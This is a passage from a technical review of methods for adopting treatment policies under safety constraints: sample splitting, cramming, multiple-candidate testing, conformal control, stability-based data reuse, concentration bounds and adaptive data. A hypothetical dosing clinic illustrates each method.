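Each test keeps its guarantee, but the error levels of the two tests add up. The clinic can therefore test each policy at 2.5% and adopt either one that passes. This is valid even though the tests are dependent, because it doesn't matter for the sum of the error levels that the data used to choose π̂₁ are also used to test π̂₂. If both halves propose "high for A, low for B", that policy passes each test 35% of the time and at least one test 58% of the time, ignoring the dependence. It passes a single test on 2,000 patients 67% of the time.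 Cross-fitting gives the clinic better proposals but a weaker test.

Averaging the two harm estimates uses data from all 2,500 patients, but it estimates the average harm of two different policies. Suppose one half of the data yields the policy "high for A, standard for B", with a harm rate of 0.125, and the other yields "low for A, high for B", with a harm rate of 0.21. The average is 0.1675, which is within the limit even though the second policy is unsafe.

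The average describes a lottery that assigns each new patient to π̂₁ or π̂₂ with equal probability, and a clinic with an average limit could use that lottery. But to guarantee the lottery's safety in a finite sample, the clinic would generally have to combine two half-sample bounds at 2.5% each, which gives a wider margin than one half-sample test at 5%.

Neither version tests the policy the clinic would most like to use, one learned from all the patients. Jia, Imai and Li (2024) make the same point about cross-validation in *The Cram Method for Efficient Simultaneous Learning and Evaluation*. Cross-validation measures a learning algorithm's average performance over many training sets, but a clinic needs to know how well the one policy it will deploy performs.

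The clinic could also split the data at random many times, so that the result depends less on any single split. If it adopts any policy that passes in at least one of K splits, the violation probability can be as high as K · δ. A safer rule is to adopt a policy only if, in at least half of the splits, it is the candidate and passes the test at level δ/2. In each split, an unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ/2, so the expected share of splits with such an error is at most δ/2. By Markov's inequality, that share reaches one half with probability at most δ. This holds even if the test samples overlap.

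The rule makes the result more reproducible but loses some power. Even if every split sets aside 2,000 patients for the test and yields the policy "high for A, low for B", that policy meets the rule only about 57% of the time.

### Adding up the improvements

The cram method of Jia and colleagues evaluates the policy learned from the whole sample. With 2,500 patients in five batches of 500, it works like this:

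1. Learn a policy from the first batch. Estimate how much it improves on the baseline, using the other 2,000 patients.
2. Learn a new policy from the first two batches. Estimate how much it improves on the previous policy, using the remaining 1,500.
3. Continue in this way until one batch remains, then add up the estimated improvements.
4. Learn the final policy from all 2,500 patients, and use the sum as the estimate of its improvement over the baseline.

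The method saves data because a policy usually changes most at the start, when data from many patients is still available to evaluate the change. Later policies differ little, so a small sample is enough to compare them. An ordinary sample split is the special case of this method with two batches.

Jia and colleagues compared cramming with sample splitting in simulations of 77 designs from a 2016 data challenge. Cramming reduced the standard error by more than 40%, about as much as tripling the test sample would, and also produced better policies. On data from a trial of a synthetic oestrogen for prostate cancer, the two methods gave similar estimates, but cramming had a much smaller standard error.

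A clinic could cram the harm estimate in the same way and adopt the final policy if the upper confidence bound on its harm rate is below the limit. The bound is valid only in large samples, and only if the policies settle down quickly enough. No data remain to evaluate the last change of policy, so the method leaves that change out of the estimate. If the last batch moved the clinic from "high for A, low for B" to "high for everyone", the harm rate would rise by 0.03 without affecting the estimate. An omission of that size may be tolerable when estimating reward, but for a safety constraint it could be the entire gap between the harm rate and the limit.

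### Several candidates, one test sample

In an ordinary split, the clinic uses the whole test sample to test one candidate, which it picked using a small proposal sample. It can reduce the risk of having picked a poor candidate by testing several on the same patients.

*Fixed-sequence testing*, a standard procedure in drug trials, lets the clinic test several candidates without a correction for multiple tests. The clinic uses the proposal sample to order its candidates, for example from lowest to highest estimated harm. It then tests them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe policy can pass only if the first unsafe policy in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

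Suppose the clinic tests "high for A, standard for B" first, then "high for A, low for B", then "high for everyone". With 2,000 test patients, it nearly always gets the first policy and reaches the second 67% of the time. Its expected reward is about 0.60, compared with 0.55 if it proposes either of those two policies alone. The weakness of this method is that the search ends if the first policy fails its test.

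CSPI-MT avoids this by testing the candidates jointly. Cho and colleagues designed it for *threshold policies*, which treat everyone whose score, such as age or predicted benefit, is above a cutoff. In the proposal sample, the method estimates each cutoff's chance of passing. If ĝ is the estimated gain over the baseline, σ̂ the standard deviation of each person's contribution and m the size of the test sample, that chance at the 5% level is

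Φ( ĝ · √m / σ̂ − 1.645 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The simpler version, CSPI, proposes the single cutoff with the highest product of this chance and the estimated gain. HCPI used only a yes-or-no prediction of whether a policy would pass. CSPI-MT starts with the cutoff that is most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains, as long as it predicts that all of them will still pass together.

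The test then needs a wider margin, but the increase depends on how similar the candidates are. Two policies with cutoffs at ages 50 and 51 treat almost everyone alike, so their estimates rise and fall together and a second test adds little risk. CSPI-MT simulates this correlation to find the margin. For five candidates at the 5% level, the margin ranges from 1.645 standard errors if the estimates are perfectly correlated to 2.32 if they are independent. In large samples, all the bounds hold at once with probability 95%, so the clinic can choose any policy that passes.

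Cho and colleagues compared CSPI and CSPI-MT with HCPI on simulated data and on a French experiment that compared public with private job counselling for 33,797 unemployed people. The outcome was whether people found work within six months, and the policies used age as the score. At the 5% level, on two simulated problems, CSPI and CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test. On the French data, they found one 50% more often. HCPI with a finite-sample bound never found one. On a third problem, where nothing improved on the baseline, picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain was wrong more than 80% of the time, while all the tested methods stayed within their error levels.

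Much of this advantage comes from the estimator, not from testing multiple candidates. CSPI tests only one cutoff and still more than doubles HCPI's success rate, because it uses a doubly robust estimator while HCPI uses inverse-propensity weights. In the simulations, the estimator's outcome model also had the correct form, which a clinic can't count on. Extra candidates helped most in a problem where treatment had no effect on three quarters of people, so many cutoffs were equally good and which one looked best depended on noise.

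CSPI-MT's guarantee holds only in large samples and covers one outcome, which must not fall below the baseline's level. A clinic could use harm as that outcome, but it would then have to choose candidates by both reward and harm, which the published search doesn't do.

### Keeping the baseline where the evidence is weak

A candidate policy that changes fewer decisions is also easier to compare with the baseline, because patients whose decisions stay the same add no noise to the difference. If a policy leaves 75% of patients on the baseline, the standard error of the difference falls by about half, as it would with four times as many test patients. The clinic gives up no reward if the patients left on the baseline had nothing to gain from the change.

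*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for such patients by checking where good policies disagree. Its algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated reward, along with all others that the data cannot clearly separate from it. It then modifies each of these others to abstain wherever it disagrees with the first policy. Finally, it uses fresh data to choose among the abstaining policies, counting each abstention as the average of the two treatments' outcomes plus a small bonus p. A larger bonus leads to more abstention.

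For safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues run this algorithm on the proposal sample with five bonuses from 0 to 0.20 and replace every abstention with the baseline's decision. They test the resulting policies on the test sample, each at one fifth of the error level, and adopt the first that passes. They need to divide the error level because they keep testing after a policy fails. If the clinic started with the most cautious policy and stopped at the first failure, it could test each policy at the full level.

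Their main theorem concerns how quickly the regret falls. Without further assumptions, the regret of a learned policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. With abstention, Sawarni and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks roughly with 1/n:

regret ≤ constant · ( d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( p · n · κ² )

Here d measures the flexibility of the policy class and κ is the smallest propensity. The result is less useful to the clinic than it appears, because the theorem adds the bonus p to the learner's reward for each abstention, whereas the clinic gets no such bonus when a patient stays on the baseline. The bound is also loose: with p = 0.05, κ = 0.1, d = 5, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, it is about 8 times the unspecified constant, although rewards lie between 0 and 1.

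Sawarni and colleagues tested their abstaining method only on synthetic data, with two treatments and between 200 and 5,000 observations. They compared it with two versions of HCPI and with a plain split that proposes the policy with the highest estimated reward. The plain split did better with up to 500 observations. From 1,000 observations, the abstaining method found improvements most often and gained the most. Its error rate stayed at or below the nominal 5%.

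The method abstains based on uncertainty about the reward, not about harm. A dose that clearly works but harms too many patients would not trigger abstention, so the clinic would need a separate harm test to reject it.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

A clinic can also move only part of the way from a safe policy to a better one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀ and an optimised policy π₁ whose safety nobody has tested. They limit how much more likely an action may become:

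π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) )

The smallest β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the optimised one. Suppose the safe policy gives type B patients the standard treatment with probability 0.80 and each of the two doses with probability 0.10. The optimised policy gives them the high dose with probability 0.90 and each of the other two options with probability 0.05.

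| β | High dose | Low dose | Standard | Harm, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.122 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 9 or more | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.230 |

If the clinic knew these harm rates and applied the limit of 0.20 to type B patients, it would choose β = 1.5. But it has to estimate the rates from patients treated under the safe policy, using inverse-propensity weights. As a precaution, the method adds one imaginary patient who has the largest possible weight and comes to harm. It raises β step by step and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

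The resulting guarantee differs from the one for a split. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected cost, averaged over all the data that the clinic might have collected, is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε,

where B is the largest possible cost and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single observation. The bound doesn't limit the violation probability. With 500 type B patients, the imaginary patient adds only about 0.01 to the estimated harm near the limit, whereas a 95% confidence bound would add about 0.06. The clinic would therefore end up above the limit roughly 40% of the time, although never above 0.23 in this example.

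The method needs a safe policy that takes each action at least some of the time, known action probabilities and a stable mix of patients. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation over many rounds, so Prinster and colleagues used approximations in their experiments. They also still split the safe policy's data, training the optimised policy on one part and calibrating β on another.

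The experiments tested the method outside clinical dosing. In one, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a synthetic version of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept that rate near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because fewer evaluations were wasted. In another, a learner chose which data points to label in three regression datasets. The method kept violations at the target of 20%, and the final predictions were sometimes better than without control.

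Prinster and colleagues also tested a related calibration method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives. One alternative, Learn Then Test, discarded more because it limits the probability that the share of false claims exceeds the target, which is a stronger guarantee than limiting the average share.

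A clinic that needs to limit the violation probability can still use the clipped policies. It can test them on the safe policy's data, provided that the optimised policy came from other data. It tests them in order of increasing β, each at the full error level, and stops at the first failure.

### Learning and testing on the same data

SNPL, a 2025 method by Cho and colleagues, chooses and tests policies on the same observations. It relies on *algorithmic stability*, an idea from research on data privacy. If replacing any one observation hardly changes which policies the algorithm selects, the selection cannot depend much on chance features of the sample. A selection is ε-stable if such a replacement changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

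To achieve this, SNPL adds random noise when it shortlists policies. It gives each policy a safety score, the smallest of the policy's lower confidence bounds over all constraints. Going through the list, it adds noise to the score and to the threshold, and shortlists policies whose noisy score exceeds the noisy threshold until it has a fixed number (ten in the experiments). It then computes joint bounds for the shortlist without noise and returns the policy with the best estimated goal outcome among those that meet every constraint. If none does, it returns the baseline.

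Since the selection still depends slightly on the data, the final bounds must use a stricter error level. For n observations and a violation probability of at most δ, that level is

δ′ = (δ − b) · exp( −γ²/2 − γ · √( ln(2/b) / 2 ) ),

where γ = ε√n and b can be any number between 0 and δ. With δ = 0.10 and γ = 0.1, as in the experiments, the best choice of b gives δ′ ≈ 0.081, so reusing the data costs little. The method requires known propensities and a finite list of policies. It handles several constraints at once, and it comes in a finite-sample and a large-sample version.

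Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on a company's randomised experiment with text messages. The policy had to increase user retention without raising message costs by more than 50%. They had 2,949 policies to choose from, and they ran 300 simulations at each of several sample sizes, drawing the samples from about 13,000 observations. They compared SNPL with splits that used 25%, 50% or 75% of the data to propose one policy, and with a test of all 2,949 policies using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of tests.

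The improvements reported in the abstract, up to 300% in detection and 150% in policy gains, both come from the finite-sample version. At 8,000 observations, SNPL found a passing policy about four times as often as the best alternative. At 12,000, it did so 99% of the time, compared with at most 34% for the others, and its average gain was 150% larger. The large-sample version had a smaller advantage. At 1,000 observations, it found a passing policy about 50% more often than the best alternative, and at 4,000 the Bonferroni method achieved a larger gain.

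Under a normal approximation that ignores correlations between policies, SNPL's margin is 2.65 standard errors of a whole-sample estimate. This is narrower than the Bonferroni method's margin of 4.15 but wider than the 1.90 for a split that uses a quarter of the data to propose a policy. However, SNPL has ten chances to pass, while each split tested only one candidate. Cho and colleagues did not compare SNPL with a split that tests several candidates.

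The published settings also raise doubts about whether stability explains the result. The noise on each safety score has a scale of at least 3,200/√n in this experiment, which is about 29 at n = 12,000, while the policy values lie between 0 and 1. If the experiment followed these settings, the data had little effect on the shortlist, which was close to a random draw from the list and so needed no stability correction. A random draw could still do well here because the company had built the 2,949 policies from most of a dataset of 1.2 million observations, so many of them may have been good already. The experiment would then itself be a sample split, with about 1% of the data in the test sample.

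A second experiment fits this interpretation. Cho and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations with much clearer differences between policies, and built the list from simple cutoffs instead of earlier data. No method returned an unsafe policy.

| Method | Found a policy (2,500 on list) | Average gain | Found a policy (500 on list) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 25% to propose | 51% | 0.051 | 47% | 0.046 |
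| Split, 50% to propose | 40% | 0.040 | 40% | 0.038 |
| Split, 75% to propose | 21% | 0.018 | 21% | 0.017 |
| Bonferroni | 54% | 0.036 | 63% | 0.050 |
| SNPL | 20% | 0.024 | 19% | 0.021 |

SNPL found a policy about 20% of the time with either list, as one would expect if its shortlist hardly depended on the data. Cho and colleagues explain the poor result differently. They say they designed the method for weak signals and large policy classes, and that it may need other settings here.

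The plain split that kept 75% of the data for the test had the largest gain with the longer list, but testing every policy with a Bonferroni correction was best with the shorter one. A clinic with nine deterministic policies is closer to the shorter-list case and might not need to split its data. If it divides its 5% error level by nine and tests every policy on all 2,500 patients, "high for A, standard for B" still nearly always passes.

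Plain splitting is also the safer choice when the clinic cannot list its policies in advance or predict how its search will behave. SNPL needs a finite list of policies, and cramming needs a learning algorithm that stabilizes. A split works with any method of proposing candidates, and with an exact test its guarantee holds at any sample size. The clinic can recover some of the lost reward by testing a few candidates in a fixed order, which preserves both this flexibility and the guarantee.

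## What can be guaranteed with a small sample?

Calling a learner safe at the 5% level can mean any of three things. An *exact guarantee* keeps the violation probability at or below 5% at every sample size. An *approximate guarantee* treats an average as normally distributed or resamples the data with a bootstrap, so it keeps the probability near 5%, and how near depends on the data. A *tolerance guarantee* lets the policy exceed the limit only slightly, such as a harm rate of 0.21 when the limit is 0.20.

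Terms like "approximately safe" usually refer to the approximate guarantee, as with the "semi-safe" versions of HCPI and "quasi-Seldonian" algorithms. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022) describes a method that tests a policy after every training step, and calls the test approximate because a bootstrap bound's actual error rate can differ from its nominal rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method for training language models with a safety test based on Student's t. The paper notes that such intervals are exact only if the sum of the measurements is normally distributed, and an appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that is exact for bounded measurements.

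CSPI-MT's safety guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the sample size goes to infinity, so it does not establish the error rate with 100 patients or 10,000. For finite samples, Cho and colleagues measure the method's *calibration error*, the distance between the actual error rate and the chosen one. A test that is far too cautious is therefore badly calibrated, even though it is safe. The "no-harm guarantee" in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) is also asymptotic. In that paper, a language model writes N answers and a scoring rule picks one. The method chooses an N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer is positive.

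*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives a tolerance guarantee. In its "relaxed feasibility" setting, the learner returns a policy that may exceed the limit by up to ε and whose reward is within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, this takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dosing clinic has two patient types, three treatments and one step, so ε = 0.01 would take about 60,000 patients times an unknown constant. The clinic could make this guarantee strict by aiming for 0.19 instead of 0.20, but that would rule out "high dose for everyone", whose harm rate is 0.195.

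A single result can combine a tolerance with an approximate error rate. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% probability. The user sets the 0.05 tolerance in the constraint, and the 95% probability is approximate.

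### From an average to a bound

Suppose n patients have all received the candidate policy π. Patient i has a cost Zᵢ between 0 and R, the costs are independent with mean C(π), and Ĉ is their average. If the cost records only whether a patient was harmed, R is 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that Ĉ falls below C(π) by t or more, and R is the only information about the cost distribution it uses.

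The proof starts with Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applying this to the exponential of λ · Σᵢ (C(π) − Zᵢ), for any λ > 0, gives

Pr( Ĉ ≤ C(π) − t ) ≤ e^(−λnt) · ∏ᵢ E[ e^(λ(C(π) − Zᵢ)) ].

The product appears because the patients are independent. Let L(λ) be the logarithm of one factor. Then L(0) = 0, and the slope L′(0) is also 0 because C(π) − Zᵢ has mean zero. The second derivative L″(λ) is the variance of some variable confined to an interval of length R, and no such variable has a variance above R²/4. So L(λ) ≤ λ²R²/8, and

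Pr( Ĉ ≤ C(π) − t ) ≤ exp( −λnt + nλ²R²/8 ).

The right side is smallest at λ = 4t/R², where it equals exp(−2nt²/R²). Setting this to δ and solving for t gives the upper confidence bound

U = Ĉ + R · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

At the 5% level with R = 1, the margin is 1.22/√n. With 100 patients it is 0.122, so a policy passes the safety test at a limit of 0.20 only if at most 7 of them come to harm.

The normal approximation uses a margin of 1.645 · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the observed costs. For a harm rate of 0.165, s is about 0.37 and the margin is 0.61/√n, about half of Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it uses the largest possible standard deviation, which is 0.5 for a cost of 0 or 1, and multiplies it by 2.45 instead of 1.645 so that the bound holds for any distribution within the range. Hoeffding's inequality therefore needs about four times as many patients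 to reach the same margin.

An *empirical Bernstein bound* also holds at every sample size, but it uses the observed spread:

U = Ĉ + s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7R · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The last term covers the risk that s is too small by chance. It shrinks at a rate of 1/n, so it matters mainly in small samples. SNPL's finite-sample version uses the same kind of bound, with slightly different constants.

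HCPI's lower bound on reward does not carry over directly to an upper bound on harm. HCPI first caps each weighted return at a value c, chosen using one twentieth of the data. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on reward stays valid. Capping weighted harms would also lower their average, so an upper bound computed from them could fall below the true average harm. The clinic has to either keep the full range of weighted harms in the formula, or cap the weighted values for unharmed patients and compute a lower bound on the share of patients who are unharmed.

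### How many patients a policy needs

A policy passes about half the time when its slack equals the margin. Under the normal approximation, this happens at

n = ( 1.645 · σ / slack )²,

where σ is the true standard deviation of the cost. "High dose for type A, low dose for type B" has a harm rate of 0.165, a slack of 0.035 and σ = 0.371, which gives about 305 patients. For an 80% chance of passing, 1.645 becomes 1.645 + 0.842 and n rises to about 700.

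The table shows roughly how many patients are needed for a 50% chance of passing at the 5% level. In the first two rows, the candidate policy chose every patient's treatment. In the third, the clinic gave each of the three treatments with equal probability and used inverse-propensity weights. In the last, the trial had only a 1/100 probability of giving a patient the treatment that the candidate would choose.

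| Policy and data | Normal | Exact binomial | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 0.165, own data | 305 | 370 | 1,270 | 1,220 |
| Harm 0.195, own data | 17,000 | 17,400 | 49,700 | 59,900 |
| Harm 0.165, propensity 1/3 | 1,030 | 1,280 | 4,160 | 11,000 |
| Harm 0.165, propensity 1/100 | 36,400 | 45,000 | 144,000 | 12.2 million |

The weights raise 305 to 1,030 because only a third of the trial patients received the treatment the candidate would have given them. They loosen Hoeffding's inequality most, since its margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. The empirical Bernstein bound is no better than Hoeffding's in the first row, where harm is common and the sample is small, but in the last row it needs about 85 times fewer patients.

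When harm is yes-or-no and all weights are equal, the exact binomial test is the best choice. It guarantees the 5% error limit at every sample size and needs only about a fifth more patients than the normal approximation in the first row. When harm is graded or the weights are unequal, no such test exists, and the clinic must choose between a wide bound and an approximate one.

### When the normal approximation fails

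The normal approximation understates the risk when harm is uncommon. If a sample happens to contain few harmed patients, the estimated rate and spread are both too low, so the margin shrinks when the clinic needs a larger one. The simulation in the HCPI paper can mislead here because Thomas and colleagues were computing *lower* bounds. On data with a long upper tail, their t-test started out too cautious and approached the nominal 5% error rate as the sample grew, whereas an upper bound on such data would not be cautious enough.

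The next table shows how often a nominal 5% test based on the normal approximation passes a policy whose harm rate is exactly at the limit.

| Limit | Patients | Propensity | Recorded harms expected | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2,000 | 1 | 400 | 5.5% |
| 0.20 | 305 | 1 | 61 | 6.4% |
| 0.20 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 500 | 1/100 | 1 | 37% |

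The number of recorded harms is a better guide than the number of patients. In the last two rows, the clinic expects one recorded harm and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If it sees none, the estimated rate and spread are both zero, so the policy passes with an upper bound of zero. A bootstrap does not help, because resampling a column of zeros gives only zeros.

Bounds that hold at every sample size avoid this mistake, but the number of patients they require varies widely. Suppose the limit is 0.01 and no patient has come to harm so far. The policy passes under the normal approximation however few patients have been treated. The exact binomial test requires 299 patients, the empirical Bernstein bound 862, and Hoeffding's inequality almost 15,000.

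For common harms, the policies that an approximate test wrongly passes at least tend to be only slightly over the limit. With 305 patients who received the candidate, a policy with a harm rate of 0.20 passes 6.4% of the time, one with 0.21 less than 3%, and one with 0.24 about 0.1%. This is close to a tolerance guarantee. The trial with a propensity of 1/100, where about five of the 500 patients received the new treatment, offers nothing close to one. In that trial, a policy with a harm rate of 0.24 passes 30% of the time, and one that harms half of all patients passes 8% of the time.

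Asymptotic theorems do not show whether a given sample is large enough. Cho and colleagues' theorem for SNPL assumes that the outcome's variance stays above some positive number for every treatment and context. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, which satisfies the assumption, but a clinic with 2,000 patients would probably never see it.

### How long a worse baseline can last

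A valid test can keep a clinic on an inferior treatment for decades. Suppose the clinic can give a candidate policy to 500 trial patients a year, while 5,000 others receive the standard treatment until the candidate passes one planned test. "High dose for everyone" needs 17,000 trial patients for an even chance of passing, because a harm rate of 0.195 is very hard to distinguish from 0.201. Recruiting that many takes 34 years. The high dose would have helped 30 more of every 100 patients, so the patients outside the trial miss 51,000 successful treatments over that time.

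The choice of bound matters more for policies with moderate slack. "High for A, low for B" needs about seven months of trial patients under the normal approximation and two and a half years under Hoeffding's inequality. The longer wait means about 2,000 fewer successful treatments. The exact binomial test would take less than two months longer than the normal approximation, so the clinic can have an exact guarantee here without waiting as long as Hoeffding's inequality requires. It could also first adopt "high for A, standard for B", which has an even chance of passing after about 85 patients and recovers half of the possible gain.

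In experiments, too, tests with finite-sample guarantees have missed improvements. On Mountain Car, HCPI with its concentration inequality never changed the initial policy when it had 50 runs, while the repeated version with a bootstrap could find improvements with about that many. In the 2024 comparison by Cho and colleagues, HCPI's finite-sample test, which used Hoeffding's inequality, found no improvement even though at least half of the cutoffs were better than the baseline. On the French data, with 20,000 test observations, the test's margin at the 5% level is 0.097, so a policy would have had to raise the estimated share of people finding work by almost ten percentage points to pass.

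A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a policy is harmful. If a clinic reports only "failed", readers can't tell whether the policy had an estimated harm rate of 0.17 and too few patients, or an estimated rate of 0.30. They can distinguish the two cases if the clinic also reports the upper bound and the number of recorded harms.

### Small groups inside a safe average

Every calculation so far concerns an average over patients. Suppose 5% of the clinic's patients are frail, and a policy harms half of them and 16.5% of everyone else. Its average harm rate is 18.2%. With 2,000 patients on the policy, it passes the exact test about two times out of three, and that result is correct because the policy satisfies the average constraint. It would still satisfy the constraint if it harmed 86% of frail patients and the rate for everyone else stayed the same.

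Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, start from a similar worry. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a learner that maximises the average will treat the whole group. They define harm as a bad outcome in someone who would have had a good one without treatment, and limit the probability that this happens to the next person:

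Pr( Y(π̂(X)) < Y(0) ) ≤ α.

Here Y is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, Y(0) is the outcome without treatment, and Y(π̂(X)) is the outcome under the learned policy. In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds at every sample size and does not require a correct model of the outcomes. The method computes a p-value for each new person by comparing them with people in the experiment, and treats them only if the p-value is at most α.

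Nobody can observe this kind of harm directly, because each person is either treated or not. At the dosing clinic, the standard treatment works for 40% of patients and the high dose for 70%. The share who would do well on the standard treatment but badly on the high dose could be anything from 0 to 30%, and no amount of trial data would narrow that range. The method therefore has to guard against the worst case of 30%. With α = 0.05, the clinic could give the high dose to only about one patient in six, because success rates are the same for both types of patient and can't be used to identify who would be harmed.

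The guarantee is an average over people and over the data the experiment might have produced. If α is 0.05, a group that makes up 5% of the population can be harmed every time. An algorithm can also return a harmless policy half the time and one that harms 10% of people the other half. A limit on the violation probability, by contrast, does not restrict how bad the policy is in the 5% of cases where the test errs. Prinster and colleagues, whose conformal method also controls an average, conclude that neither kind of guarantee strictly dominates the other.

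To protect a group, the clinic has to test that group separately, and the sample-size calculation then applies to the group alone. A test sample of 2,000 contains about 100 frail patients. A policy that harms half of them would almost certainly fail the separate test, but a safe policy with a harm rate of 0.165 among frail patients would pass only 21% of the time. Giving that safe policy a 50% chance of passing would require about 370 frail patients, or 7,400 patients in total.

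If the clinic adopts a policy only when every group passes, it can test each group at the full 5% level, because an unsafe policy must pass the test in at least one group where it is unsafe. Requiring every group to pass reduces power, so the trial needs more patients. With ten equal groups and a harm rate of 0.165 in each, it needs about 1,500 patients per group, or 15,000 in total, for an 80% chance that all ten pass under the normal approximation, compared with 700 in total for a test of the average.

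The clinic could instead switch only the groups that pass and leave the others on the baseline. It then has to correct for multiple tests, as it would with several candidate policies. With a limit of 0.20, a group with fewer than 14 test patients cannot pass the exact test even if none of them is harmed. Such a group stays on the baseline unless the clinic collects more data or assumes a model that lets it use evidence from other groups.

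## What changes when the policy collects its own data?

So far the clinic has worked with a finished trial whose treatment probabilities never changed. An online learner collects its own data, and its earlier results affect which treatments later patients get. Online learning causes two problems for sample splitting. The proof of the safety guarantee requires the two halves of the data to be independent, but the halves of a randomly split history may not be. The learner also keeps proposing new policies, so it runs many tests, each of which can pass an unsafe policy by mistake.

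### How one half of the history leaks into the other

Suppose the clinic tries two new doses, both with harm rates just above the limit of 0.20. In the first stage, it gives each dose to 100 patients. In the second, it gives the dose that harmed fewer patients to 200 more. It then randomly splits the patients in each stage into a proposal half and a test half, and proposes the dose used in the second stage.

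The clinic makes this proposal without looking at the test half, but it can see from the proposal half which dose reached the second stage. That dose got there partly because of good luck among first-stage patients who are now in the test half. On average, it harmed about 8.9 of its 50 first-stage test patients instead of the expected 10. It passes a nominal 5% test on all 150 of its test patients about 7% of the time. If ten doses had competed for the second stage, the error rate would be about 14%.

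Splitting by time solves this problem. If the clinic chooses a dose using data from the first stage and tests it only on the 200 patients in the second, the choice is final before those patients arrive. Their outcomes therefore cannot influence it, and the error rate is 5% again.

Guo and Xu (2026) describe the general problem in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*. The records of an adaptive trial are dependent because each patient's treatment depends on what happened to earlier patients. This is true even if the patients, including how each would respond to every treatment, are independent draws from one population.

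Dependence can also bias a simple average. Suppose the clinic gives the high dose to one type B patient and stops if that patient is unharmed, but otherwise tries a second patient. The observed harm rate is then 0.15 on average, although the true rate is 0.24. If the clinic instead stops when the first patient is harmed and otherwise tries a second, the average is 0.33. A learner that adopts treatments quickly after good results is therefore prone to underestimating harm, which is the more dangerous error.

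### What known propensities repair

The inverse-propensity estimator removes this bias if the learner records its own treatment probabilities. Let eₜ(a | x) be the probability, given everything that happened before patient t, that the learner gives treatment a in context x. For a policy π fixed in advance, the weighted cost of patient t is

Zₜ = [ π(Aₜ | Xₜ) / eₜ(Aₜ | Xₜ) ] · Cₜ.

As in a trial with fixed probabilities, the expected value of Zₜ is C(π), and here this holds given any history. The running sum of the differences Zₜ − C(π) is therefore a *martingale*, a total whose expected next change is always zero.

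Hoeffding's inequality still works for a martingale. Its proof for independent patients multiplies one factor per patient and bounds each factor separately. With adaptive data, the same proof can start from the last patient. Given the history, that patient's factor is at most exp(λ²R²/8), so the proof can replace the factor with this number and move on to the patient before. If every propensity is at least κ, the largest weighted cost is R = 1/κ, and the bound after n patients is

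U = Ĉ(π) + (1/κ) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the clinic's trial, with 2,000 test patients and every propensity at 1/3, this margin was 0.082. If the learner lowers a treatment's propensity to 0.05, the margin can reach 0.55, which makes the bound useless for a limit of 0.20. A learner that tests policies on its own data therefore has to keep its propensities well above zero, even for treatments that look bad.

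A normal approximation would give a narrower margin, but with adaptive data an estimate may not be normally distributed even after a long run. Guo and Xu demonstrate this with LinUCB, a common algorithm that fits a linear model to each action's rewards and picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. In their simulation, the context is −4 or 1 with equal probability, and the two actions have expected rewards of 1/2 and 1/12 whatever the context. The algorithm models each action's expected reward as a straight line through zero, which is wrong for both actions. Guo and Xu kept each action's probability at 0.01 or above and ran the algorithm 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each.

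The runs settled into one of two patterns. If the algorithm has mostly used an action in context 1, it fits a line with a positive slope, which makes the action look good in context 1 and bad in context −4. If it has mostly used the action in context −4, the slope is negative and the action looks good there and bad in context 1. The algorithm therefore keeps using each action in the context where it has already used it most, and which action ends up with which context depends on chance in the early rounds. As a result, about half of all cases get the worse action.

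The inverse-propensity estimate still approaches the right value in these runs, but its variance depends on which pattern the run settled into, so its distribution across runs is not normal. The unweighted estimate does not approach the right value.

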